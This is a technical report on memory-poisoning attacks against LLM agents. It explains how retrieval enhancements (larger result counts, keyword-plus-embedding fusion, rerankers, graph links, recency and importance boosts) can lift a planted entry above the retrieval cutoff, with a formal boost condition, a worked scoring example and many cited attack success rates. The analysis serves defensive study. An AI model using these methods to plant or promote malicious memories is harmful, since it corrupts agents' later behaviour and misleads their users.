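# Planted memories that enhanced retrieval promotes: how the attack works and what limits it

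## How an agent's memory is searched, and what falls below the cutoff

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a mail client. The model retains nothing between sessions, so developers give agents a memory store, a searchable collection of entries (notes, turns of past conversations, documents, extracted facts). A store soon holds more text than a model can use well at once, so a search picks out a few entries for each new request, and the model receives none of the others.

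Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious text into an agent's memory store so that it influences the agent in a later session. Whether it works depends largely on how the store is searched. Many memory systems add search steps to recover useful entries that a plain comparison with the query would rank too low. Anyone who can write to the store can try to make those steps retrieve a planted entry, and this report covers attacks of that kind.

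Some agents don't search their memory. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of planted memories that lie dormant until a later session, covers three arrangements: the whole memory goes into the model's context (the text it is given when it answers), a separate agent manages the memory, or a search selects entries by meaning. Only the third arrangement has a cutoff that an entry can fall below.

### One query through standard search

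Standard search begins with an embedding model, which converts a piece of text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The system computes an embedding for every entry in the store, and for each query when it arrives. It then gives each entry a match score, usually the cosine of the angle between the entry's embedding and the query's. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little to do with each other.

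Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on systems that answer from retrieved documents, write the whole procedure in one line:

$$R(q, \mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q), E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

Here *q* is the query, *E* the embedding model, σ the similarity function and *D*₁ to *D*ₙ the stored texts. Top-k means the search keeps the *k* highest-scoring texts and passes them to the model. Designers choose *k*, and some systems pass on five entries while others pass on thirty.

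The cutoff is the score of the last entry admitted. If *k* is 5 and the best scores are 0.71, 0.66, 0.63, 0.60 and 0.58, the cutoff is 0.58. Entries at 0.57 and 0.05 are both left out, and the model gets no sign that either exists. The cutoff therefore depends on how closely the other entries in the store match the query. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) demonstrates this with an attack that adds a single malicious text per query to a document collection. In one collection, where the fifth-ranked clean document had an average similarity of only about 0.64, the malicious text reached the top five every time. The attack occasionally failed in collections with many closely relevant documents.

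### Useful entries that the search misses

*SYNAPSE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a memory system for conversational agents, gives an example of what this procedure misses. A user asks, "Why am I feeling anxious today?" The cause is a schedule conflict that the agent logged weeks earlier. A search by embeddings may retrieve recent mentions of anxiety but miss the note about the schedule, which has no wording in common with the question. The paper attributes this failure to the search's built-in assumption that a memory is relevant exactly to the degree that it resembles the query.

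The example is a thought experiment. The claim that the two texts also have no overlap in their embeddings is slightly overstated, because any two texts get some match score. The schedule note isn't retrieved because other entries score higher and fill the *k* places.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *Locomo-Plus* to measure how often agents miss a relevant memory that doesn't resemble the question. They wrote pairs of an early remark and a later question whose right answer depends on it, discarded pairs in which the two were similar in wording or meaning, and inserted the rest into long conversations. In one example, a user says they want no distractions before an exam, and much later asks whether to start a new television series. A top-5 embedding search feeding GPT-4o scored 15.6% on these questions, compared with 45.3% on the older benchmark LoCoMo, which asks about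 stated facts.

The search does not explain the whole drop. GPT-4o was given the entire conversation, with no cutoff, and its score still fell from 63.0% to 21.1%. Part of the difficulty is evidently noticing that an old remark bears on a new question, but the model also had to find that remark in a long transcript. *CUE-Mem* (2026), a benchmark of implicit cues in conversations that include images, better separates finding a remark from using it. The best memory systems averaged 38.5 and 41.9 points with two different answering models, and the same models scored 80.8 and 78.4 when given the relevant evidence. So most of the loss on this benchmark came before the model began to answer, either because the system never kept the cue or because the search did not return it.

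The system in *T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem at storage by attaching to each entry descriptions of situations in which it might later matter. A note about a colleague's seafood allergy can then be retrieved when the user asks where to take the team for dinner. The system scored 74.8% on the Locomo-Plus questions, against 48.6% for the best competing system in the paper's comparison. Weidong Guo worked on both the benchmark and the system, so the result needs an independent test, but the size of the gain suggests that a good share of the missed entries could have been retrieved.

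Retrieval depends on the wording of the stored entry as well as the question. Memory systems often summarise or split what they store, and He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Tax* that this can lower the ranking of evidence even when the system has preserved it. The rewriting sometimes scattered a fact over several entries, buried it among unrelated material, or rephrased it in words less like those a user would choose. On one of their three benchmarks, all eleven memory systems scored below a plain two-round search of the raw conversation, with each of three answering models. An elaborate memory system can therefore cause some of the retrieval failures that a better search is needed to fix.

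### Six ways of reaching further down

A retrieval enhancement is any added step that can admit an entry which standard search would leave below the cutoff. Promotion is the entry's move across that line. The enhancements in use fall into six rough families:

- The system can return more results, which lowers the cutoff.
- It can run several search channels side by side, typically one for meaning and one for exact keywords, and pool what they find.
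- It can rewrite the query, or break it into parts, and search with each version.
- It can fetch a longer list than it needs and have a reranker, a slower second model, score the candidates again.
- It can add priority signals to the match score, such as an entry's age, its past usefulness or the trustworthiness of its source.
- It can follow graph links from entries that match the query to entries connected with them, whatever their own match scores, which is how the system of Jiang and colleagues is meant to reach the schedule conflict.

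These families differ in which entries they can reach. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that reordering a fixed top-k list cannot bring back anything the first search excluded. A reranker or a priority signal can promote entries from below the cutoff only if the first search fetches more candidates than the model will receive. The system in *Utility Under Attack* (2026) fetches these extra candidates, then ranks them all by a weighted sum of similarity, trust, observed effectiveness, age and source. Links, by contrast, can lead to entries that the first search did not fetch.

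### Who can write to the store

A planted entry is one that an attacker has caused the agent to store. The attacker doesn't need access to the database. A writer here is any party whose text or links end up in the store, whether the user, another speaker, a tool, a web page, or another agent. Most writers only supply text, and the agent or the software around it decides what to keep.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent comes to save something to memory. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, even if the instruction is in a document it was only supposed to read. It may follow a standing policy in its system prompt (the developer's general instructions) to save whatever seems important. It may summarize a long session when the context fills up, and include an outsider's text in the summary along with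 everything else. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, including any step an attacker inserted. According to the paper, current systems have no robust way to track an entry's provenance, meaning who wrote it and through which channel it arrived.

The access that attackers need varies just as much. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks that require write access to a document collection, others that require only a conversation with the agent, and one in which the attacker controls only a web page that the agent visits during its normal work. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran 1,227 test cases on ten language models without defences and found that text arriving indirectly, through tools or from other agents, corrupted the models' later behaviour more often than user input did.

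### Stored, retrieved, acted on

A planted entry can do damage only if the agent stores it, a later search returns it, and the model acts on it. An attack can fail at any of these stages, and a single success rate doesn't show which one.

Dash and colleagues measured the first stage separately from the other two. They exposed two agent systems, HERMES and OpenClaw, to malicious material in one session, inspected the memory store, and asked a related question in a new session. HERMES stored the malicious instruction in 66.7% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.3%. Of the stored instructions, 64.7% influenced a later answer on HERMES and 17.4% on OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging over the types gives an end-to-end rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw.

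The paper attributes much of the difference in later influence to how the agents read their memory. HERMES copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a planted entry doesn't need to be found by a search. OpenClaw consults its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. This is consistent with retrieval being an obstacle for an attacker, but the comparison is limited because both agents ran on a single model, they differ in other ways, and the second rate combines retrieval with action.

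Gao and colleagues used filters that check entries before storage, and sorted each case by whether the filter blocked the planted text, the search failed to return it, the model received it but was unaffected, or it caused the bad answer. When a single record carried the whole harmful claim, the filters blocked 40.2% of cases. When the attacker had split the claim into several innocent-looking records, the main obstacle was the search, which failed to return the full set in 38.6% of cases even though the store held the pieces. When the search did return them all, the attack succeeded 83.6% of the time. A search step that gathers scattered records more reliably would presumably help such an attacker as much as an honest user, though the experiment did not vary the search to test this.

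Another attack, InjecMEM, had similar results. Lin and colleagues report that, on the memory system tested, it succeeded in 76.6% of the cases in which the search returned the planted entry but in only 35.6% of all cases, which implies that the search returned the entry a little less than half the time.

Figures like these need careful reading because papers define "attack success rate" differently. Dash and colleagues define it as the share of attempts that result in a stored entry. *MemoryDojo* (2026) defines it as success within the session where the injection occurs, and separately measures behavioural reach, which counts runs where the attacker's aim is met in at least one later session. For a study of retrieval, the more useful definition is the share of targeted queries on which the attacker gets what they want, with the criterion for success stated each time.

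### Matching the query, or being lifted over the cutoff

The best-known earlier attacks get planted entries retrieved by making them match the query strongly. The standard example is PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack on document collections. Tran and colleagues describe each of its planted passages as having one part that secures retrieval and another that steers the answer. *With Argus Eyes* (2026), which is mainly about content that searches overlook by accident, calls this the opposite case, content made "over-retrievable by design", and notes that a handful of texts per question were enough in collections of millions. AgentPoison, also from 2024, brought the approach to agent memory. Its planted entries score highly only when the query contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Lin and colleagues report a success rate of at least 80% with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned.

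Neither attack needs an enhancement, because the planted entry's own match score is among the *k* highest and standard search retrieves it.

In an attack by promotion, the planted entry's own match score stays below the cutoff, and an enhancement makes up the difference, which may be small. To tell the two kinds of attack apart, one can switch the enhancement off and run the query again. The entry will still come back if it matched on its own, but will disappear if the enhancement had promoted it. In the anxiety example, the schedule conflict would disappear, and so would a malicious entry that an attacker had connected to the same chain of links. Jiang and colleagues list memory poisoning among the risks of their system, but they attribute it to the central storage of user profiles, not to the links.

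Some attacks involve both a direct match and promotion. *MemoryGraft* (2025) plants false records of past successes in a store whose search pools keyword and embedding results, so an entry has to match strongly on only one of the two. An entry retrieved through its keywords matches the query well, but it has still been promoted relative to a search that uses embeddings alone.

The literature has no settled name for attacks that rely on promotion, and the nearest terms can mislead. *Led to Mislead* (2026) uses "rank promotion" for the effect of writing text so that a ranking model places it higher, which is closer to the direct approach. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) names the property under attack, but it deals with memory that has graph links, one of the six families. Tran and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal (wrong answers, biased answers or private data),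 so they would group an entry that matched the query with one that an enhancement lifted over the cutoff.

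## Why promoting low-ranked entries gives an attacker a path

The argument that retrieval enhancements help attackers has three premises:

1. The model reads only the entries that the search selects.
2. An enhancement ranks entries partly by signals other than their match with the query.
3. A writer controls some of those signals.

If all three are true, a writer can raise an entry's rank without making it resemble the query. If the entry rises far enough, the model reads it even though standard search would have left it out.

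Any memory with a cutoff satisfies the premise about selection. Designers use signals other than similarity because useful entries often match the query poorly. *MemCoRe* (2026), a paper on a memory system that links related facts, reports that switching off the step that follows links mainly hurt one category of questions. It concludes that links help find evidence that is logically related to the query but doesn't resemble it. The system in *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems* (2026) gives each entity named in the query a fixed amount of activation, which spreads along weighted links. It returns the passages attached to the most activated nodes, so a passage's own similarity to the query does not affect its ranking.

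Writers can control some of these signals. Some systems let a writer add links directly. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* reports that the memory products Zep and Graphiti accept a fact that joins two entities, LightRAG accepts entities and relationships, and a reference memory server for the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools) lets every connected agent create relations. The memories it studies also extract links from the text they accept, so a writer who can supply only text still influences the links. Other signals, such as recency, need no special access, because any newly written entry is recent.

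Attackers rarely have complete control over a planted memory, though. In *ShadowMerge* (2026), an attack on shared graph memory, the attacker sends one message from an ordinary account. The attack works only if the system extracts the intended relation from that message, merges it into the right place in the graph, and later retrieves it. The attacker in *MAFIA* (2026) can't write records. The agent writes them after answering the attacker's queries, and only if those queries get past an auditor. Attackers may also be unable to control some ranking signals. The fabricated memories in *Utility Under Attack* carried the trust label "untrusted", so a ranking that used trust would count against them.

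### Match plus boost

Many enhanced searches compute a score of this form:

$$S(q,e) = m(q,e) + b(q,e)$$

Here *m* is the match score of entry *e* for query *q*, multiplied by whatever weight the system gives it. The boost *b* is the part of the score that comes from everything else. Let *c*(*q*) be the final score of the last entry admitted. A planted entry *p* gets in when

$$b(q,p) > c(q) - m(q,p)$$

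The right-hand side is the boundary gap, the score that the entry must gain to displace the last one admitted. To be promoted, the planted entry must be among the candidates the system scores, and the writer must be able to boost its score by more than this gap. The gap can change because rival entries have boosts too, and a writer may be able to lower those boosts.

The same condition covers other enhancements with small changes. Returning more results adds no boost but lowers the cutoff, so the gap shrinks. A reranker replaces the match score with a second score, so the boost is the difference between the two once they are on the same scale. For PageRank, which scores entries by a random walk over links, *Selection Integrity* derives an approximate version of the condition that an operator can compute before any attack. It also proves a general limit for systems where content alone decides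 which entries are candidates and links can add only up to a fixed maximum to the score. In these systems, a writer who changes only links can alter the selection only if that maximum is at least the difference in content score between the last entry admitted and the first one left out.

Real systems can allow large boosts. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a study of memory in coding agents, tests a score that weights similarity to the query at 3.0, importance at 2.0 and recency at 0.5, with each rescaled from 0 to 1 across the current candidates. A language model rates importance, so a writer could influence that rating only through the wording of the entry. Importance and recency can together add up to 2.5 to an entry's score. Against a rival with no boost, that would offset five-sixths of the similarity gap between the best and worst matches among the candidates.

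In this invented example, a system gives a weight of 0.5 to match, 0.3 to link activation (how much activation reaches the entry through links from the query's entities) and 0.2 to centrality (how well connected the entry is overall).

| Entry | Match | Link activation | Centrality | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.175 + 0.270 + 0.060 = 0.505 |
| Genuine | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.275 + 0.120 + 0.060 = 0.455 |

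Suppose the genuine entry would otherwise take the last available place. Standard search keeps the genuine entry because it scores 0.55 and the planted entry scores 0.35. In the enhanced search, the planted entry starts from a weighted match of 0.175, which leaves a boundary gap of 0.280. Its boost of 0.330 is larger than that gap, so it takes the genuine entry's place.

With the other figures unchanged, any activation above about 0.73 is enough for the planted entry to be retrieved. At the maximum activation of 1, it would need a match of only 0.20. If the designer had chosen weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the genuine entry would have outscored the planted one, 0.495 to 0.455.

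### What the attacker gains

An entry that relies on a boost doesn't have to resemble the query. The attacker can write it about something else, or write it before knowing how users will phrase their questions.

One planted statement can also corrupt the answers to many queries. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two questions about the Stuxnet malware, how to mitigate it and how to detect it. Both answers depend on which technique the malware uses, so a false relation about the technique can corrupt both. An attack that matches queries directly would need separate text for each question.

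A security test that uses standard search won't reveal the problem, because the planted entry stays below the cutoff and looks harmless. For example, *Selection Integrity* found that adding links changed what several graph searches returned, but not what plain vector search returned in the memory product Mem0.

Testing an attack without every stage of the search can also make it look stronger than it is. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) notes that earlier tests of malicious instructions in documents gave the reranker a fixed list that already contained the altered documents. When the researchers re-indexed the collection and ran the whole search, one in five attacks on documents at rank 10 never reached the reranker. Some of the added text had diluted the document's content and made it a worse match. A useful test therefore has to run the search the way the agent does.

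### Measuring how much a writer can change

The exposed surface of a memory is the share of queries for which a fixed write budget is enough to change what the model reads. If *Q* is a set of test queries, *b*<sub>B</sub>(*q*) the largest boost a writer can cause with budget *B*, and *g*(*q*) the boundary gap, then

$$X(B) = \frac{|\{q \in Q : b_B(q) > g(q)\}|}{|Q|}$$

The attacker's budget has to be fixed because unlimited writes could swamp the genuine entries and take the *k* places without any enhancement. *MAFIA* caps the number of attack queries for this reason. The cap is also realistic, since a system that logs activity by user could flag an abnormal rate of writing.

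Measuring an attacker's budget as a share of the store can mislead. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) planted one, three or five documents per target query in a system that searched by both keywords and meaning. With five per query, planted documents reached the results for every query in one collection and 91% of queries in another. They made up 0.10% and 0.14% of the collections, but the attacker had written each one for a specific target query.

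*Selection Integrity* comes closest to measuring how exposed a memory is to promotion. On four graphs, six added links of ordinary weight changed the selected entries for 32–50% of the queries that the system answered through its graph. The figure would be lower for a whole memory, for two reasons. The researchers attacked each query separately, so each query got its own six links. They also left out the 25–36% of all queries for which the system found no starting point in the graph and fell back on embeddings. The added links couldn't affect those queries.

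Changing which records are selected also doesn't always make the answer wrong. In another test, on 200 questions, the attacker could supply only short passages of text, from which the system extracted its own links. The passages brought a chosen record into the top five for 41.5% of the questions. The model had answered 140 of the questions correctly before the attack, and it got 8 of those wrong afterward. The chosen record was also the first one below the cutoff, so a record much further down would have needed a larger boost.

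### Why not simply match the query?

An attacker who can write to the store could ignore the enhancements and write entries that closely match the query. *Utility Under Attack* tested this by adding 360 fabricated memories, 1.2% of the store, and asking 120 questions. A fabricated memory ranked first for every question, and accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. The paper calls the attack trivial and treats the result as a lower bound on what such attacks can do. An attacker who knows the questions in advance and faces no filter has little reason to rely on the enhancements to promote an entry.

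Matching the query closely has drawbacks, however. PoisonedRAG, the attack on document collections, puts a copy of the expected query at the start of each planted passage, which *GRADA* (2025) points out makes the passages easy to identify. Once the model had been given the passages, the attack also succeeded more often without the copied query. Documents that start far from the query are even harder to promote. According to *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), changing individual words isn't enough to lift them into the results. Its method adds whole sentences of relevant material and doesn't require the change to go unnoticed. An entry with a boost can do without this added text. Promotion may leave other traces, such as a burst of new links to one entry, but a filter that checks only the text of entries won't detect them.

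Planting an entry on one topic also limits the attack's range. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack in which a single interaction plants an entry on a chosen topic, and says that a similarity search is unlikely to return the entry for unrelated queries. The paper presents this as an advantage because the agent behaves normally on other topics, but it restricts an attacker who wants to influence many kinds of task.

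The restriction is looser when the tasks resemble one another. In the *MemoryGraft* experiment, 10 planted records in a store of 110 accounted for 23 of the 48 records retrieved over twelve ordinary data-analysis tasks. The attackers had worded the planted records to resemble common work, and the agent's pooled search may also have promoted some of them.

A planted entry also has more trouble winning on match as the store fills with good entries. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested attacks on a standard question set, where most queries retrieve only one correct text, and on expanded versions with more correct texts. Attacks succeeded less often on the expanded versions, where the search returned more correct texts with higher similarity. One attack that used each planted text more effectively lost less of its success than the others, so the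 competition weakens attacks but doesn't rule them out. A boost lets the attacker compete on a signal where the genuine entries are weaker. In the invented example, the planted entry is 0.20 behind on match but 0.50 ahead on activation.

When an attacker knows the question and the memory store holds few entries, it is easier to plant an entry that matches the question directly. Relying on retrieval to promote a low-ranked entry becomes more attractive when genuine entries match well, when a filter looks for text that copies queries, or when the attacker wants one entry to affect many questions.

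### Genuine entries gain too

An enhancement raises genuine entries as well as planted ones, and it may raise the genuine ones more. In the invented example, the planted entry loses its place again if the genuine entry's activation rises from 0.40 to above 0.57. Designers add enhancements because they expect genuine entries to rise like this often. *MemCoRe* reports that the system's recall of the relevant evidence fell from 62.2% to 42.1% without the steps that merge and link entries. Showing that an enhancement can promote a planted entry therefore doesn't establish that it makes the system less safe.

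The enhancement can add the planted entry to the results for some targeted queries and remove it for others. It increases exposure overall if it adds the entry more often than it removes it. Running the same queries with the enhancement on and off, with nothing else changed, shows how often each happens.

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) ran a similar test on a collection of 67,941 security questions and answers. Each of the 50 attacks used a pair of documents that both had to appear in the top five results. With embedding search alone, 19 pairs (38%) succeeded. When the search also counted keyword matches, those 19 failed and none of the other 31 succeeded, at any of three weightings.

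The result is less reassuring than it looks, because Thornton had tuned the documents to the embedding search. Pairs tuned to both embedding and keyword search succeeded in 20–44% of trials, although those trials used a sample of only 2,000 documents and the rates aren't directly comparable. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, all 25 pairs were retrieved with or without keyword search.

Comparisons of other enhancements show a similar pattern. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found that PoisonedRAG's success on one question set fell from 88.2% to 13.25% when they added a reranker, but they also began splitting documents into smaller pieces, so the drop can't be attributed to the reranker alone. An attack adapted to both changes stayed above 88%. Liang and colleagues found PoisonedRAG less effective against graph search than against plain search. They attribute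 this partly to extraction, which can drop the false statement, and partly to a ranking that favours well-connected entities, since newly planted entities are not well connected. *KEPo* (2026) similarly explains that ordinary planted text forms isolated clusters with low rankings, and it also presents an adapted attack that works. That attack still works when the system falls back on plain search, which suggests that it doesn't depend on promotion alone.

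These experiments mostly start with planted text that already succeeds in standard search, and then add an enhancement. The enhancement can raise such text's ranking only a little but can lower it a lot, so this design is much better at finding attacks that the enhancement blocks than attacks that it enables. None of the studies takes planted entries that standard search leaves below the cutoff and reports how many get in when only the enhancement is added. *MemoryGraft* attributes much of its success to pooling two search channels but reports no run with only one of them. *Selection Integrity* does measure records crossing the cutoff because of a writer's links, and there is good evidence that the links were the cause, since passages of the same form about unrelated entities had no effect. However, the records that crossed were genuine ones belonging to other parties. Planted entries should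 behave the same way, because the condition for promotion doesn't depend on who wrote the entry, but the experiment didn't test them.

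## More results, more search channels and more queries

The simplest retrieval enhancements widen the search by passing more results to the model, searching by keyword as well as by meaning, or using several queries. A planted entry then has a lower cutoff to clear, or several cutoffs instead of one. Whether clearing one is enough depends on how the system combines its lists of results.

### Returning more results

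Raising *k* only lowers the cutoff, so it is the easiest enhancement to study on its own. When *k* rises from 5 to 10, an entry ranked eighth is retrieved without its writer having to raise its score.

A search with a fixed *k* also returns *k* entries when nothing in the store is relevant. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, proposes a common format for agent memory and tests it on a store of 100 facts. Eight of the test questions had no answer in the store, but the search returned entries for all eight because the system had no minimum score. In such cases, a planted entry only has to match the question slightly better than the other weak matches do.

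The benchmark by Gao and colleagues provides direct evidence on *k*. It sorts planted memories into three levels:

- At level 1, a single entry states the harmful claim outright, for example that a service has moved to a new address which the attacker controls.
- At level 2, the attacker splits the claim over several innocent-looking entries.
- At level 3, a single entry stays harmless until a condition arises, such as the agent preparing a month-end report.

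With *k* set to 3 and no defences, the agents gave the attacker's intended answer in 45.4% of level 1 tests, 51.7% of level 2 tests and 76.7% of level 3 tests, averaged over ten models. The levels differ in both the content and the number of entries, so these figures don't show that splitting a claim makes it more effective.

The researchers then varied *k* and kept the test cases, model, memory and scoring the same. The corruption rate rose with *k*, most steeply at level 2, starting at about *k* = 2. This is because the model receives all of a split claim only when the search returns its lowest-ranked piece. Suppose the pieces rank first, third and sixth. A top-1 search returns one of them, a top-5 search returns two, and only a search with *k* of at least 6 returns all three. The same increase in *k* would not help a single harmful entry that already ranks first.

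Another of their results fits this explanation. When the search lowered the scores of entries from less trusted sources, corruption at level 2 fell from 51.7% to 17.0%, but it fell by only 2 points at level 1 and 5 points at level 3. Pushing one piece of a split claim below the cutoff is enough to leave the set incomplete.

The extra results brought no measurable benefit on these tasks. Without planted entries, accuracy was very low when the agent retrieved nothing, but it levelled off once the agent retrieved one entry, probably because the tasks needed little evidence. A question whose answer depends on several genuine memories should gain from a larger *k* for the same reason that a split claim does.

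Two features of the experiment limit how well the result applies to deployed systems. The search ranked entries by the words they shared with the query and did not use embeddings. Each test case also had its own store, containing only its background entries and the planted ones. In a store with thousands of entries, many more genuine ones would compete for each additional place, so raising *k* by two or three would probably matter less.

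A larger *k* may also retrieve planted entries that rank lower because the memory system rewrote them. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four existing attacks on four memory systems. When the researchers put the attack text directly into the store, the search returned it in 93.1% of cases. The rate was 77.9% when the memory system first processed the text as usual, which can mean summarising or rewording it. A slightly larger *k* would recover the missing entries if they ranked just below the cutoff, but the comparison doesn't show how far they fell.

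In the same experiments, adjusting the attack text to match likely queries made it easier to retrieve but reduced how often the harmful content survived storage, from 59.4% of cases to 47.3%. An attacker who can rely on a large *k* presumably needs less of this adjustment, and so loses less of the harmful content in storage.

### Keyword search beside embedding search

Embeddings cope well with paraphrase but can blur exact strings such as a surname, an invoice number or an error code. Many systems therefore run a keyword search as well, usually with a scoring formula called BM25. For a query *q* and an entry *e*, a common version is

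$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,e) = \sum_{t \in q} \mathrm{idf}(t)\,\frac{f(t,e)\,(\kappa+1)}{f(t,e) + \kappa\left(1-\lambda+\lambda\,\frac{|e|}{L}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words *t* of the query. The factor idf(*t*) is large for words that few entries contain, *f*(*t*,*e*) is the number of times the word occurs in the entry, |*e*| is the entry's length and *L* is the average entry length. The constant κ controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and λ controls how much the formula penalises long entries. An entry scores highly if it is short and contains the query's rarer words, regardless of the entry's meaning.

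The simplest way to combine the two channels is to take the union of their results. The agent in *MemoryGraft* retrieves the three best records by BM25 and the three best by embedding similarity, and gives the model every record on either list. *MemoryGraft* argues that this widens the range of tasks for which the agent retrieves a planted record.

The paper has no single-channel run for comparison, but its totals limit how much the union can have contributed. If both channels returned three results for each of the twelve queries, they returned 72 results in total. The agent retrieved 48 records, so the other 24 results were duplicates. Either channel alone would have returned 36 records, so pooling added 12. Even if all 12 were planted, each channel alone would have returned at least 11 of the 23 planted records.

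So the union promoted at most 12 of the 23 planted records relative to embedding search alone, and perhaps none. The planted share of a single channel's results could have been between 31% and 64%, compared with 48% for the union, so pooling may have lowered it. Some of any increase would come from returning more text, since the union passed on an average of four records per query instead of three. A fair test of the second channel would compare the union with an embedding search that returns four records.

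The researchers also wrote the queries by hand. They counted only the records retrieved, not how often the agent then followed the unsafe procedures in them.

### Combining ranks and combining scores

A union of two top-*k* lists can return up to 2*k* entries. A system that wants to pass on a fixed number has to merge the lists into one ranking, and raw scores from different channels aren't comparable. A cosine can't exceed 1, whereas a BM25 score has no fixed upper limit. Munirathinam compares three rules for merging, which the paper applies to lists from several memory stores:

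$$S_{\text{rank}}(e) = \sum_i \frac{1}{60 + r_i(e)} \qquad S_{\max}(e) = \max_i s_i(e) \qquad S_{\text{sum}}(e) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(e)$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the entry's position in list *i*, counted from 0, *s*ᵢ is its score in that list, and *w*ᵢ is a weight the operator chooses. An entry missing from a list gets no credit from that list. The first rule, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only positions, not scores. The second takes the entry's best score in any list, and the third adds up its weighted scores.

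In the experiment, the attacker controlled one of three memory stores. The two honest stores always placed the correct entries at the top of their lists, followed by random irrelevant ones. The rogue store filled the top of its list with the attacker's entries. Each of the 20 queries had two correct entries, and the system passed on five results per query.

Under the maximum rule, five entries from the rogue store were enough to take 80% of the results, and the share of correct entries retrieved fell from 100% to 50%. Under reciprocal rank fusion, the attacker took none of the results, even with 50 entries.

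This result follows from how entries are scored. An entry at the top of the rogue store's list and on no other list scores 1/60, or about 0.017. A correct entry that comes first in one honest store and second in the other scores 1/60 + 1/61, or about 0.033. The scores that the rogue store reports do not change these numbers.

None of the attacker's entries reached the top five, partly because the honest stores also returned some of the same irrelevant entries. Each query had only two correct entries, which left three places to fill. An irrelevant entry on just one list would have scored lower than the attacker's first entry, so the entries that filled those places must have appeared on more than one list.

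The weighted sum with equal weights did as well as rank fusion in this test, but Munirathinam warns that one rogue store can dominate the weighted sum by inflating the scores it reports. The paper limits its claim about rank fusion to cases where most stores are honest and agree on the right answer.

By default, Munirathinam's system writes each new memory to every store, so an entry planted through the ordinary write path would be in all of them. It could then appear on every list, and each list would add to its score. The experiment tests protection against a compromised store, so it provides little evidence about entries planted in honest ones.

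Rank fusion can also promote such an entry. If a system merges one keyword list and one embedding list, a planted entry that comes ninth on both scores 2/68, or about 0.029. A genuine entry that comes first on one list and is missing from the other scores only 0.017. The planted entry therefore ranks higher, even though it is outside the top five on both lists.

This advantage is large in practice because systems merge only short lists. Munirathinam's system fetches 20 candidates from each store when it needs five results. If it merged two lists of that length, an entry in last place on both would score 2/79, or about 0.025, which is more than an entry at the top of only one list could score. Any entry that both channels fetch therefore outranks every entry that only one fetches. This also undermines the purpose of adding a second channel, which is to find useful entries that the first one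 misses.

The rule for combining search channels affects which planted entries are retrieved. With a union or maximum rule, an entry that matches very well in one channel can be retrieved even if it matches badly in the other. Rank fusion favours entries that match moderately well in both channels, which may help text that covers a topic in ordinary language and uses its usual terms.

### Hybrid search as a defence

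A weighted sum of rescaled scores has a different effect again, because a poor match in one channel counts against the entry. Thornton uses this kind of hybrid search:

$$S(q,e) = \alpha\,\hat v(q,e) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,e)$$

The embedding score *v̂* and the keyword score *b̂* both run from 0 to 1 for each query. If α is 0.7, an entry with a perfect embedding score and no matching keywords gets a combined score of 0.70. A rival with an embedding score of 0.8 and a keyword score of 0.6 gets 0.74 and ranks above it. A union of the two channels would have retrieved the first entry despite its lack of matching keywords.

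This is why Thornton's hybrid search could block every attack tuned only to embeddings, while *MemoryGraft* describes a second channel as helping the attacker. The two papers combine the channels by different rules and use different planted text. The records in *MemoryGraft* imitate common tasks in both wording and meaning, so keyword search was less likely to reject them.

Thornton's figures are not all directly comparable because the paper uses two measures of success. The looser one counts an attack as successful if both documents of a pair reach the top five for the target query. The stricter one also requires that the search return the documents for fewer than 30% of a set of harmless queries, so that they stay hidden until needed. The abstract reports 38% on the looser measure alongside figures of 20–44% on the stricter one.

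| Attack tuned to | Search | Both documents in the top five | Also rarely returned for harmless queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Embeddings only | 38% | 6% |
| Embeddings | Hybrid, α = 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 | 0% | 0% |
| Embeddings and keywords | Hybrid, α = 0.7 | 100% | 20% |
| Embeddings and keywords | Hybrid, α = 0.5 | 100% | 36% |
| Embeddings and keywords | Hybrid, α = 0.3 | 100% | 44% |

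On the looser measure, hybrid search stopped none of the pairs tuned to both channels. These pairs may have succeeded partly because they competed with a smaller sample of documents. Thornton did not test them against embedding search alone on that sample, so it is unclear whether the keyword channel hindered them, helped them or made no difference.

Just adding keywords to the documents worked much less well. Thornton tried 25 combinations of keyword density and channel weighting, and none got both documents into the top five. An attacker apparently has to write for both channels from the start.

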